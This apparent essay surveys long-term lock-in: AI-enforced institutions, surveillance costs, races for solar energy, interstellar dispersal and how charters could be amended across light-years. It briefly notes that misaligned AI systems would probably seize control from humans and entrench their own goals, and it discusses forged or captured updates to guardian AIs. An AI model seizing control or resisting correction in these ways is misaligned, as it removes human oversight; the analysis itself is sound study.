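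All of this assumes that people can first solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of giving an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it than AI companies do. They reason that human-level AI would be enough, that the institution could study each AI system for as long as it liked, and that the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' values.

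### Keeping rivals out

The third step assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power that wants to keep it. To stay dominant, it would have to prevent three things: weapons able to destroy it everywhere, a rival of similar strength, and unauthorised departures into unsettled space. Anyone who escaped could build their own civilisation and return as a threat. The danger from departures would end once the institution had settled everything within reach.

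In the most extreme version, one loyal AI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a rough estimate of the cost from 2022 prices, when computer chips with at least the estimated power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the cost would drop to about $3 trillion a year after 30 years. They think much less surveillance would be enough, since most people could not build a superweapon or a starship in secret.

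The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. Toby Ord has estimated that these have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilisation for good. At that rate, the chance of one doing so within a million years would be about 63 per cent. But AI systems would be much harder to destroy than people. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust that stops plants from growing, and computers could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

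Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the steps about storage and outside threats solid, but are somewhat less certain about the step in between, that AI systems could stay loyal. They know of no convincing reason why this would be impossible, but they cannot show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. A society lasting trillions of years would need the technology to leave the Solar System and might encounter unknown physics, but they still think such a society is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere.

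Their main exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when the two first met. The models they cite suggest that this meeting is probably billions of years away, so it matters little to an empire meant to last ten million years. If star systems are easy enough to defend, the institution could keep its territory even after such a meeting. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put all but a few dozen galaxies out of reach. After that, an institution that controlled its own group of galaxies would never meet another outsider.

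### Copies that cannot confer

Light lag prevents a capital from supervising its settlements, but copies of one mind would not need supervision if they wanted the same things. Two copies 50 light-years apart could both refuse, on the same day, to let a warship leave, without exchanging a message. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilisation could spread across many galaxies in this way and still keep its values. If two branches met after millions of years with different habits, they could resolve the differences using a procedure that both had stored before they separated.

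This works best for simple goals. According to the same essay, a complex goal is better left to a central interpreter, as far as communication allows. The centre could put great effort into each difficult question, and unsure agents could ask it. Everyone would then follow one answer, even if it was somewhat arbitrary. If agents interpreted the goal separately, they might slowly develop different values and come into conflict.

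Copies of the AI in distant star systems could not get answers from the centre in time. Suppose the founders told every copy to "preserve democracy", and settlers 50 light-years from the centre started making thousands of digital duplicates of themselves before each election. The local AI would have to decide whether each duplicate gets a vote. If it asked the centre, it would wait a hundred years for a reply, during which the settlers might hold 25 elections. If it decided alone, a copy of the AI in another system with slightly different evidence might decide the opposite. Even if the AIs in 99.9 per cent of a billion star systems gave the same answer, those in the other million would not.

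Each ship could carry its own panel of stored interpreters, which would remove the wait for an answer, but the panels would still have different evidence. The founders could write a cautious default for every unclear case, such as leaving the local law unchanged until an answer arrives. But no such default is neutral, because leaving the law unchanged in this example would let the settlers with the most copies win. A rule such as "no ship may leave with a weapon" raises fewer of these questions than "preserve democracy", so a few simple prohibitions are easier to lock in across such distances than a whole way of life.

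### Locking in a federation

The method would work for many forms of government. The essay's examples of values an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a religion, and the wishes of a particular group of people. An empire could use loyal machines to enforce the laws of its capital. A federation could use them to enforce the division of powers between its levels of government and to make every member hold elections. The founders could also lock in little more than a ban on interference, as in Forethought's nightwatchman plan.

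An institution could be stable against all but a few kinds of change that its founders approve of. In a federation, the machines might ignore every order to alter the constitution unless two thirds of the members had voted for the change. They would then protect the voters' power to change the law as firmly as an empire's machines would protect the emperor.

A vote protects people only if the voters can form their own opinions. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, and whoever makes them will be able to choose their preferences. A ruler could therefore fill a federation with citizens designed to support him, hold honest elections and win every time, without surveillance or force. To prevent this, a charter would have to set limits on making new minds as well as rules for counting votes.

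MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect that a world government's constitution could last an extremely long time if AI enforced it and the government had no rival states. They also think AI could let a country make promises it cannot break, such as to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would hurt the country. Such promises might make a federation's guarantee to its weakest member believable, but an emperor could just as easily promise to destroy any system that rebels.

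### Winning on Earth

Some actor would have to become dominant before any of this could happen. Jordan Stone divides the competition for control of the long-term future into three stages, and thinks one actor could win in any of them. On Earth, the winner might have the most powerful AI or machines that copy themselves. If nobody wins there, the competition moves to the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy. Stone guesses that what happens on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future, and that the contest for the Sun will determine nearly all the rest.

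Karnofsky explains why a small lead on Earth might be decisive. If AI sped up research enough, whoever developed it a few months before everyone else might soon be several centuries ahead in technology.

The leader could secure permanent power in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is safe for 10 years uses them to make itself safe for 20 more, then uses those to gain another 40. Twenty such periods add up to about 10 million years. If each period carried a 10 per cent risk of losing power, the government would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving all twenty. But if the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each time, it would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. The risk per period therefore has to keep falling, even though each period is twice as long as the last. A government that could keep improving its AI might achieve this,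 but no human government has come close.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state would make such a state nearly certain eventually. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to cause it. Neither argument shows which structure would become permanent, and the yearly chance could fall if people learned to guard against lock-in.

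### The race for the Sun's energy

If several powers are still competing after AI has transformed the economy, one might try to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm would collect about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use unclaimed resources in space to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority without attacking anyone. It suggests delaying large-scale extraction of these resources and restricting attempts to seize them.

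Growth would be slow at first and then very fast, because early collectors would power the mining and manufacturing of later ones. Armstrong and Sandberg described a plan to take Mercury apart for materials in about 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. Based on a similar model, Stone thinks a small head start could leave the leader with about five times as much energy as its nearest rival after 36 years. A rival that started four years late might need to invest $40 billion to catch up, 80 times the original $500 million.

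These figures depend heavily on how fast the industry can double in size. The table shows how many times larger than its rival the leader would be while both were still growing, and how long a billion-kilogram factory would take to grow 10^14-fold, to about the mass of Mercury.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-year lead | Advantage from a five-year lead | Time to grow 10^14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
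| 5 years | 1.15 times | 2 times | 230 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times | 47 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | About 10^18 times | 4 years |

If the doubling time is five years, a late starter could probably catch up with better technology or more money. If it is a month, a one-year lead would decide the contest. But the faster the growth, the less likely any rival would be to wait a year before starting. One critic of Stone's model compared such a wait to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

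The physical limits are also uncertain. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the 31-year plan, points out that the machines on Mercury would give off enormous waste heat. If the Sun's whole output reached the planet, its surface would heat to about 97,000 kelvin, but the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 kelvin. By the post's method, removing the whole planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, the temperature at which most of its rock melts.

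The plan's collectors are equivalent to iron sheets half a millimetre thick. If sheets a hundred times thinner worked, the builders would need only about 1 per cent of Mercury's mass and could lift it in about 14 years, even at 2,000 kelvin. Asteroids would shed heat more easily because they are small and scattered, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) uses a more cautious model, in which the swarm needs about 45 years to supply Earth with 10 to 100 terawatts, even if 99 per cent of its energy goes into building more of it. A hundred terawatts is about five times what humanity uses today, but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. If the builders reinvest only 30 per cent, exponential growth starts after 115 years. The model assumes satellite launch rates much closer to those possible with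 present-day engineering, so it may not apply well to factories run by advanced AI. Even so, the estimates vary too widely to show that a small head start would decide the contest.

Stone adds two other ways a leader could gain an advantage. The leader could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, though Stone is only about 20 per cent confident that anyone could hide the project, and even then only briefly. It could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's, which might start a race towards orbits so hot that the equipment fails.

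A power that won control of the Sun's energy could probably decide who left for other stars. It could beam energy to its own ships and interfere with rivals that relied on lasers to speed up or slow down. If several powers shared the Sun, none of them could be sure of reaching most of the galaxy first, which is why Stone expects the last stage to have so little effect on who dominates.

Some critics doubt that the contest for the Sun would matter much either, because the economy might grow so much on Earth that one country became dominant before anyone built a swarm. Stone also accepts that a much more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm.

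### Would the values and the dominance last?

Bostrom cites Robin Hanson's work on wasteful space races as a reason to want a singleton. Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values or to world domination. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software does not age, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change.

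His examples are not close parallels. Firms and nations change largely because new people join them, and programmers rarely try to keep old software working forever. An institution of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would replace its people with copies and check them constantly. But the comparison with software reveals a problem with resets. A judge restored after a million years would have to learn a million years of history before she could understand a case, and learning it might change her values. Stopping all change would solve this on a single planet, but settlers around thousands of different stars would have to adapt to conditions nobody had foreseen.

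Alignment might also fail, in which case Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AI systems with goals nobody intended would probably take control from humans. Such systems would have the same reasons to preserve their own goals, so something other than the founders' constitution might become permanent.

Karnofsky thinks competition is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, since a government with complete control at home could still face attack from outside. Competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements were too hard to attack. It might also continue and lead to a predictable result, in which the most ambitious and hardest-working beings gradually took over until most of the galaxy did little except compete for resources. Nobody would have chosen that future, but it might be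 as hard to escape as an empire. Karnofsky also describes a third possibility, a world that stays free and unpredictable because people take steps to protect its diversity. He is far from confident in any of this, and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument about the importance of this century.

Lock-in could also matter less if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful society would discover, because an empire and a federation that both kept reflecting might then end up with similar laws. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that, in that case, only institutions that refused to consider some questions could keep very different values. But a dictator who liked his own values would have good reason to avoid those questions.

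### Bostrom's case for and against a singleton

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that its main advantage is coordination. It could prevent arms races and a rush to claim the stars. If set up before a technological breakthrough, it might also stop one state or small group from using the breakthrough to take nearly everything, and might share the benefits more fairly. A singleton could also guide evolution. Without one, the beings that reproduce or compete best might replace those that enjoy music or friendship, even if nobody wanted this. A singleton could change the rules of competition so that such traits survived.

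A bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it, and there are other drawbacks. Some kinds of singleton would add costly layers of bureaucracy. Creating one by force could start a terrible war if other powers were strong enough to resist, though Bostrom notes that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

He thinks a well-designed singleton could reduce some of these problems. It could keep many different societies within it, so that a failing one could learn from the others. If it was a superintelligent machine, it might stay almost unnoticed and enforce only a few background rules. But these choices would be up to the singleton or its designers, and nobody else could force them on a bad singleton.

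Bostrom considers it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. Recent history weakens the evidence for this trend, since United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. Larger states also became easier to govern as messages travelled faster, whereas messages between stars would be far slower than any have ever been on Earth. The trend therefore gives some reason to expect a singleton on Earth, but little reason to expect one to form among star systems that are already independent.

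MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting before it settles the stars, with limits on how far any one country can outgrow the others. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce those limits could itself lock in its values, probably much sooner than open competition would. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned against trying to fix today's best guesses forever, and argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to do so. Coalition members would have some power to check each other while they decided what to make permanent, but only as long as no member could take control of the shared AI.

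## How dispersal can itself become irreversible

The future could become locked in even if no single power takes control. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as lock-in if many independent groups send out waves of colonists and a common authority can then never form. This could happen without anyone intending it, since each group could leave for its own reasons and together they could rule out a common government for everyone born later.

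### Why nobody can call a fast ship back

A launch is hard to undo because messages would travel only slightly faster than the fastest ships. A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed reaches a star D light-years away in D/v years, while a radio message takes D years. An order to stop therefore has to leave within D/v − D years of the launch. An interceptor flying at a higher fraction u of light speed has to leave within D/v − D/u years. The table gives both limits for a star 50 light-years away.

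| Ship's speed (share of light speed) | A message must leave within | An interceptor at 99.9% of light speed must leave within |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 5.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 99.9% | 18 days | It can never catch up |

A recall message is only a request, because whoever controls the ship can ignore it. Even if they obey, the ship may be unable to return. If a giant laser near the Sun accelerated it, it probably carries enough fuel to stop at its destination but none for the journey home. A government could send an interceptor to stop the ship by force, but ramming the ship would be much easier than matching its speed and boarding it, so the government would have to be willing to kill everyone on board.

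The longer a probe's voyage, the more time its owners have to decide what it should do on arrival. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill imagines small probes that carry an AGI and tiny robots, build up industry at their destination, and then construct radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If such a probe left for a star 50,000 light-years away at 99 per cent of light speed, its owners could deliberate for the next 500 years and their instructions would still reach the star before the probe did. They could claim a star system before deciding how anyone would live in it. But this works only if the probe obeys later messages and can identify whose messages to obey, which might be difficult if two governments both claimed, 500 years later, to be the one that launched it.

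Once groups have launched their own probes, later instructions would not reunite them. A union of all the groups would need every group's consent, which becomes harder to get as the number of groups grows. If each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed constitution, the chance that all accept is about 35 per cent for ten groups and about 0.003 per cent for a hundred. A smaller union could form without the holdouts, but it could not stop them from launching more ships. Groups that left for galaxies in opposite directions would eventually be unable even to exchange messages, because the space between them is expanding.

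The essay calls such coordination "permanently infeasible", which is still a strong claim. A union could form later if attacking were easy enough for one group to conquer the others, or if all the groups had left with the same charter and machines to enforce it. Dispersal is irreversible only if the groups are independent when they leave and can defend themselves afterwards.

Forethought recommends delaying launches to keep options open, and a delay of a thousand years would put only about one in five million reachable galaxies out of reach. Ships that left today could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and the expansion of space shrinks that limit by roughly one light-year a year. But anyone who left during the delay would gain a lead that the others might never make up, so the delay has to bind everyone able to launch.

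### Borders that never move

If defence dominance lets the first owners of star systems keep them, the borders they draw could last indefinitely. MacAskill expects that even if owners sold or gave away some systems, the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Such permanence requires owners who do not die or can choose their heirs, and a defensive advantage that lasts even after every important weapon exists. That advantage is uncertain, particularly between neighbouring stars.

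Treaties could also make borders permanent. MacAskill thinks two countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police machines would obey it. Such a treaty might preserve a border even if weapons favoured the attacker.

The way stars are first allocated would then matter greatly. MacAskill and Moorhouse count races to grab resources beyond Earth among the main challenges that rapid progress in AI would bring. If stars belonged to whoever claimed them first, the most powerful groups at the time of settlement would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure could produce bad results if its principles were mistaken.

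A rule that stars belong to whoever reaches them first could also divide them arbitrarily. If one country sent probes to every star in the Milky Way at 99 per cent of light speed, and a rival did the same ten years later at 99.9 per cent, the rival's probes would overtake the first country's about 1,100 light-years out. The first country would get the stars within that distance, roughly one in ten thousand of the total, and the rival would get the rest. Slightly faster probes would outweigh a ten-year lead, and the borders might reflect that difference in speed for billions of years.

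Permanent borders would at least keep a small, peaceful system safe from larger neighbours, and its people could still change their own laws. A central power could do better only if it kept most stars unclaimed until people had agreed on how to divide them, but it might keep the best ones for itself instead. Once owners had moved in, the central power could correct an unfair division only if it already had forces inside their systems.

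### Today's fortunes and tomorrow's galaxies

The best-known proposal for dividing space comes from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. It would issue claims to space that can be sold, so people who are rich when the claims are issued could end up owning many galaxies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept galaxy auctions out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington.

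The reachable universe contains about as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. If it were divided equally among 8 billion people, each would get 2.5 galaxies. Everything people own today is worth about $500 trillion. If people wanted $1 million for each galaxy, $500 trillion would buy only one galaxy in 40. Today's rich could therefore buy most of the universe only if most people sold very cheaply or if the buyers first became much richer.

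Both could happen. Russia's share sales are a precedent for the first, though people in *AI 2040* would need the money less. Alexander reports that the scenario's citizens' dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. But the same growth would enrich the buyers. If their wealth doubled every year, it would grow 40-fold in a little over five years, enough to buy every galaxy at $1 million each. Sellers would probably ask for more by then, so much depends on when trading starts. One option in the scenario's supplement on space is to make people wait before they may sell.

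The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that human fortunes would last long enough for this to matter. *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, lists what would have to be true for today's investors to end up owning galaxies. AI and robots would have to replace all human labour, governments would have to do little to redistribute wealth, and everyone would have to respect property claims of any size indefinitely. Humans would also have to keep control of their investments even though AI systems were far better at investing. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality would follow from these assumptions, but thinks AI systems allowed to own capital would end up controlling all of it.

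A later government might also cancel sales it considered unfair. That would be fairly easy while the galaxies were empty, but once the buyer's machines had arrived and built defences, cancelling the title on Earth would change nothing in the galaxy.

One critic of the scenario proposes making the shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. But the ban would block trades that both sides want. Someone who would rather have a luxurious century on Earth than a galaxy could not sell the galaxy to a person who would fill it with happy people. The critic replies that people may not sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly, and doubts that many galaxies would stay unused.

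A strict ban would also favour people alive when the division was made. If owners never died and could never transfer their shares, nobody born later would own any part of the universe. The critic's other proposal, to allocate space in stages, would leave something for newcomers, but it would require a rule for counting them. Treating all copies of a person as one claimant does not settle how to count ordinary children. A group that doubled in size every 25 years would grow about a trillion-fold in a thousand years, so if the next round gave everyone an equal share, that group would get almost everything. Giving each existing group a fixed share would remove the incentive to multiply, but it would also make the old division permanent.

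Distance makes later rounds harder to hold. Ships travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would reach the edge of the first round's territory, 1,000 light-years away, after 1,010 years. If people on Earth held the second round in year 1,000, the result would reach the edge in year 2,000. Settlers there would have to wait 990 years beside empty stars, and even if most did, those who did not would get the stars.

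Both remedies therefore need an authority present wherever settlers go. It would also have to detect disguised sales, such as an owner on Earth secretly letting a buyer decide what her machines do in a distant galaxy. Galactic anarchy has no such authority, so it would do worse than a fair central power at preventing permanent inequality. But a central power run by the rich could make inequality permanent on purpose.

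### An autocracy with its own stars

A dictator could rule some people forever without ruling everyone. MacAskill points out that a country could use AI to lock in its government at home, and that this could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Dividing space among today's states would give each of them such a share. An autocracy that received a tenth of the Milky Way would have at least ten billion stars.

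Agreements like the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040* could bring this about. *Introducing Plan A* says each country will probably either give its AI systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. If a ruler makes that choice for a whole country, its settlements could carry the ruler's values to every star they reach. MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and would be less likely to reconsider their values because nobody could make them listen to an opposing argument.

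The scenario includes rules against slavery and torture. Some of its defenders also expect dogmatic societies to change within a few thousand years, and point out that religious toleration has worked better than religious war. But technology could stop that change. A believer might ask an AI assistant to keep her faithful, and her neighbours might then do the same to prove they were just as devout. Rules against torture would not prevent this, and neither would a right to leave if nobody wanted to use it.

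Light lag would limit the autocrat too. A dictator could not supervise ten billion star systems any better than an emperor could, so the territory might break up into many local governments, some of which might reform. Suppose that in each century a fraction a of tyrannies become free and a fraction b of free systems become tyrannies. Whatever the mix at the start, the share of free systems eventually settles at

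a/(a + b).

If 1 per cent of tyrannies reform each century and 0.1 per cent of free systems collapse into tyranny, about 91 per cent of systems end up free. If loyal machines cut the rate of reform to 0.001 per cent and nothing else changes, about 1 per cent end up free. If both rates fall to zero, the starting mix of free systems and tyrannies lasts forever.

The danger therefore depends on whether tyranny or freedom is easier to make permanent. Tyrants may have the advantage, because they can design citizens who will always support them, while a free society would probably forbid this. But a free society could use machines to protect its constitution against a coup, which would bring b close to zero. The society would then stay free even if tyrannies never reformed.

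A democratic central power would do better than dispersal because it could make basic rights a condition of receiving any stars, but a tyrannical one would be worse because nobody could escape it. Without a central power, other countries could still demand that the treaty dividing space include an AI-enforced guarantee of rights. They would have to demand it before departure, while they could still refuse to sign. The autocracy might then reject the treaty and restart the race it was meant to end, so the other countries would also have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of people who did not yet exist.

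### When the fastest settlers win

Competition could also determine what kinds of society own the stars. Forethought's nightwatchman essay warns that a race to claim them might favour "locust" value systems, in which only acquiring and consuming resources matters. Hanson's argument about such races mainly concerns waste, which ends when there is nothing left to claim, but the winners would keep the stars after that if nobody could take them back.

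Suppose that stars are 10 light-years apart and all ships travel at 90 per cent of light speed. One group spends 100 years at each new star before launching its next ships, while a second spends 500 years building cities first. The first group's frontier advances at about 9 per cent of light speed and the second's at about 2 per cent. After 10,000 years, the first has spread about 900 light-years and the second less than 200. The second group would soon be surrounded, even if it began with far more people.

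This process needs many generations of settlements, and there might be only a few. Launching small probes directly to every star would take so little of the Sun's energy that a government could claim each star with a single flight, instead of crossing half the Milky Way in 5,000 hops of 10 light-years. Whoever launched first or fastest would still have an advantage, but the winner could be a society with fairly ordinary values, since competition would have had no time to change them.

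*AGI and Lock-in* suggests another way to avoid this. If people could reliably give AI systems any goal, and the systems were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goal, no set of values would have an advantage. A community of musicians could send out machines that expanded as fast as anyone else's and built concert halls only after the race for resources was over.

This reply is persuasive for people whose goals can wait, but it does not help people who object to some methods of winning. A society that refused to dismantle planets with life on them, or to create minds that suffered while working, would lose ground to one that did both. Even the musicians would have to postpone nearly all their concerts for tens of thousands of years, and those who could not bear to wait would fall behind.

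A central power would have its clearest advantage here, because it could make everyone obey a speed limit or a ban on cruel methods. Partial enforcement could be worse than none, because if a government made 99 per cent of the first settlers expand slowly, the remaining 1 per cent might take most of the galaxy.

### One mistake everywhere or many that nobody can correct

Suppose settlers must decide whether a certain kind of digital mind can suffer, and any group deciding this has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it cannot. If a central power decides for everyone, there is a 20 per cent chance that such minds will suffer everywhere. If a thousand independent groups of equal size decide for themselves, about 200 will get it wrong. The expected amount of suffering is the same, so the choice between central and independent decisions depends on how likely each kind of mistake is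 to last.

Dispersal is better at correcting honest mistakes. The 800 groups that got it right could send their evidence to the others, who could change their laws without anyone's permission. If the evidence persuaded three quarters of the others, 50 groups, or 5 per cent, would still be wrong. A central power could learn from another society's experience only if it had let some of its settlements follow different rules. If it still had an even chance of discovering its mistake without such experience, the chance of suffering everywhere would be 10 per cent.

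Evidence of suffering would not stop the 200 groups if they knew that the minds suffered and did not care. The other 800 could then do nothing except perhaps pay them to stop. A central power with enforcers in every system could prevent all of this cruelty if it were decent, or impose it everywhere if it were cruel.

These numbers hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently, and they may not. Groups that left the same planet in the same decade would share many beliefs and probably use similar AI systems, so all thousand might be wrong about digital minds for the same reason. That would combine the worst features of both arrangements, because every group would make the same mistake and no authority could correct it.

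Staggering the departures would reduce that danger. A test settlement 10 light-years away, reached at half light speed, could send home the results of its first hundred years about 130 years after its ship left. Later settlers could learn from those results before choosing their own rules. Waiting that long would put only about one in 40 million reachable galaxies out of range.

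## Changing the rules when members cannot confer

A mistake in the founding rules becomes permanent only if nobody can amend them. A good test of lock-in is therefore whether the people living under a rule could change it everywhere it applies if they came to reject it, and how long that would take.

### How long a vote takes

Suppose a common government at the centre of a region with a radius of R light-years wants to change one clause of its charter. As with an ordinary law, the proposal, the ballots and the result each need R years to travel, so the change takes at least 3R years. Each round of suggestions before the vote adds another 2R years.

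| Radius | Proposal, ballots and result | With one round of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 light-hours (the Sun to Neptune) | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| 50 light-years | 150 years | 250 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 150,000 years | 250,000 years |

Voting would be no faster without a central count. If every settlement sent its ballot directly to all the others, those on one edge would still wait R years for the proposal and then another 2R years for ballots from the opposite edge. A charter can remove the first wait only by fixing the question and the date in advance, which reduces the minimum to 2R years.

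A civilisation that lasted 10 billion years could hold more than 60,000 consecutive votes of 150,000 years each. Its constitution might change completely in that time, so it would not be locked in under the uncertainty definition. But nobody with a human lifespan could propose a change and live to see the result.

Votes take much longer when the frontier is receding. If the frontier is R light-years away and recedes at a fraction v of light speed, a message catches it after R/(1 − v) years. At nine tenths of light speed, a proposal sent to a frontier now 50 light-years away would arrive after 500 years, and the ballots would take another 500 to return. By then the frontier would be 950 light-years away, and the result would need 9,500 years to catch it. The whole vote would take 10,500 years, compared with 150 if the frontier were stationary and 500 if it receded at half light speed.

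Some settlements beyond our own group of galaxies could never take part in a vote. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light leaving sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach us. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already that far away.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many one-way signals, n, a new colony and its home galaxy can exchange before expansion separates them for good. If the civilisation spreads at a fraction v of light speed, the share of its final territory that can exchange at least n signals is

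1/(1 + vn)³.

The table applies this to voting, assuming that the first proposal is waiting when the colonists arrive.

| What a colony can do | Signals needed | Share of territory at half light speed | Share at nine tenths of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home a ballot | 1 | 30% | 15% |
| Also receive the result | 2 | 13% | 5% |
| Also join one round of suggestions | 4 | 4% | 1% |

Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, so no such limit applies among them. The nearest large galaxy outside the group, about 6 million light-years away, could exchange roughly 2,770 signals with us, enough for about 920 votes. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster could exchange about 70, enough for 23. These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) says the limits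 could change if it does not.

### Conflicting laws and absent voters

News of a successful amendment reaches the centre R years before it reaches the edge. If the edge is 50 light-years away, an experiment could remain legal there for 50 years after it became illegal at the centre. The charter could delay the amendment's starting date until everyone had heard of it, but the centre would then have to keep allowing something the voters had banned. The delay would be harmless for a rule about inheritance, but it could be fatal if the experiment might start vacuum decay.

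Two amendments can also cross in transit. Suppose one edge of the union bans copying minds while the opposite edge makes copying a right, and every settlement follows whichever amendment arrived last. Settlements near the first edge hear of the ban first, so they end up recognising the right, while those near the opposite edge end up with the ban. A shared calendar would settle which amendment came later, if nobody could falsify the dates.

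Most of the people bound by a vote might never have taken part in it. A settlement 50 light-years from where the votes are counted would receive the result 100 years after sending its ballots. If its population doubled every 25 years, it would be 16 times larger by then. At 50,000 light-years, the first people to read a proposal would live 2,000 generations after those who wrote it. The charter would also have to set a fixed list of voting settlements, because the count could never close if every new colony had to be asked.

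Very slow amendments can work if the question is simple. In 1789 the US Congress sent the states a proposal to delay any change in its members' pay until after the next election. The proposal still had the same meaning when it became the 27th Amendment in 1992. A proposal about which machines count as people might not keep its meaning for that long.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a superintelligence to keep the peace between nations on Earth, gives a hypothetical example of a decision made too early. In 1700, England trades its share of Canada to other powers for the rest of the Milky Way. We would reject that treaty today, because the governments of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up. Founders who write permanent terms for distant settlements are in much the same position.

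### Forged and captured updates

Forethought wants its nightwatchmen, the guardians that every colonising probe would carry, to accept new policies from "legitimate authorities". If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, for example, those authorities could send every guardian an instruction to watch for it. Forethought expects few such warnings to be needed, because scientists should understand the main dangers before the first probes leave.

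Anyone who could impersonate those authorities might disarm the guardians or turn them against the settlers. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues more broadly that even settlements safe from physical attack would be vulnerable to misaligned AI and harmful ideologies, which can spread at light speed. A channel for official updates would be an obvious route for both.

Digital signatures would stop most forgeries at first. But today's methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and 50,000 years into a guardian's mission, forgers would have had all that time to study its method. A ship could instead carry a long list of secret random numbers, with a copy kept at the centre, and use each number to authenticate one message. No amount of computing power can break this method if nobody reuses a number. But anyone who stole the list could forge orders, and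 every new colony would need its own list.

Neither method helps if the wrong people control the centre. Suppose a faction seizes it and sends out a correctly signed order to suspend elections. A warning from opponents would travel as fast as the order, but they may need 20 years to reach a transmitter. If guardians waited 30 years before applying any update, the warning would arrive in time. The guardians would then have to decide whether it was genuine. The charter could also require signatures from five of nine archives around different stars. A faction would then have to capture five archives to issue a false order, but legitimate updates would take longer.

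Torres asked which central body would decide what updates to make. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković finds this a little hypocritical, since Torres was willing to give a central ruler great power, but the question still needs an answer. The night-watchman essay proposes making amendments difficult and requiring the major powers to agree to them. The rules would not name the United States or China, because neither may matter in a hundred years. Defining major powers by population would avoid naming any, but it would reward whoever made the most copies of themselves.

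A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* adds that the outcome of negotiations to replace a guardian would depend on what happened if they failed. If the old rules stayed in force, whoever benefited from them could reject every offer.

### Capture and entrenchment

People can change flexible rules to serve themselves, while rules that are hard to change preserve their writers' mistakes. Forethought accepts that its own code faces both dangers. Constitutions on Earth provide examples of each.

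In March 1933, with many opponents under arrest, the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Under West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, no majority, however large, can lawfully amend the constitution to remove certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

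The United States shows how an unamendable clause can protect an injustice. Its Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved a far worse clause, which would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the 13th Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

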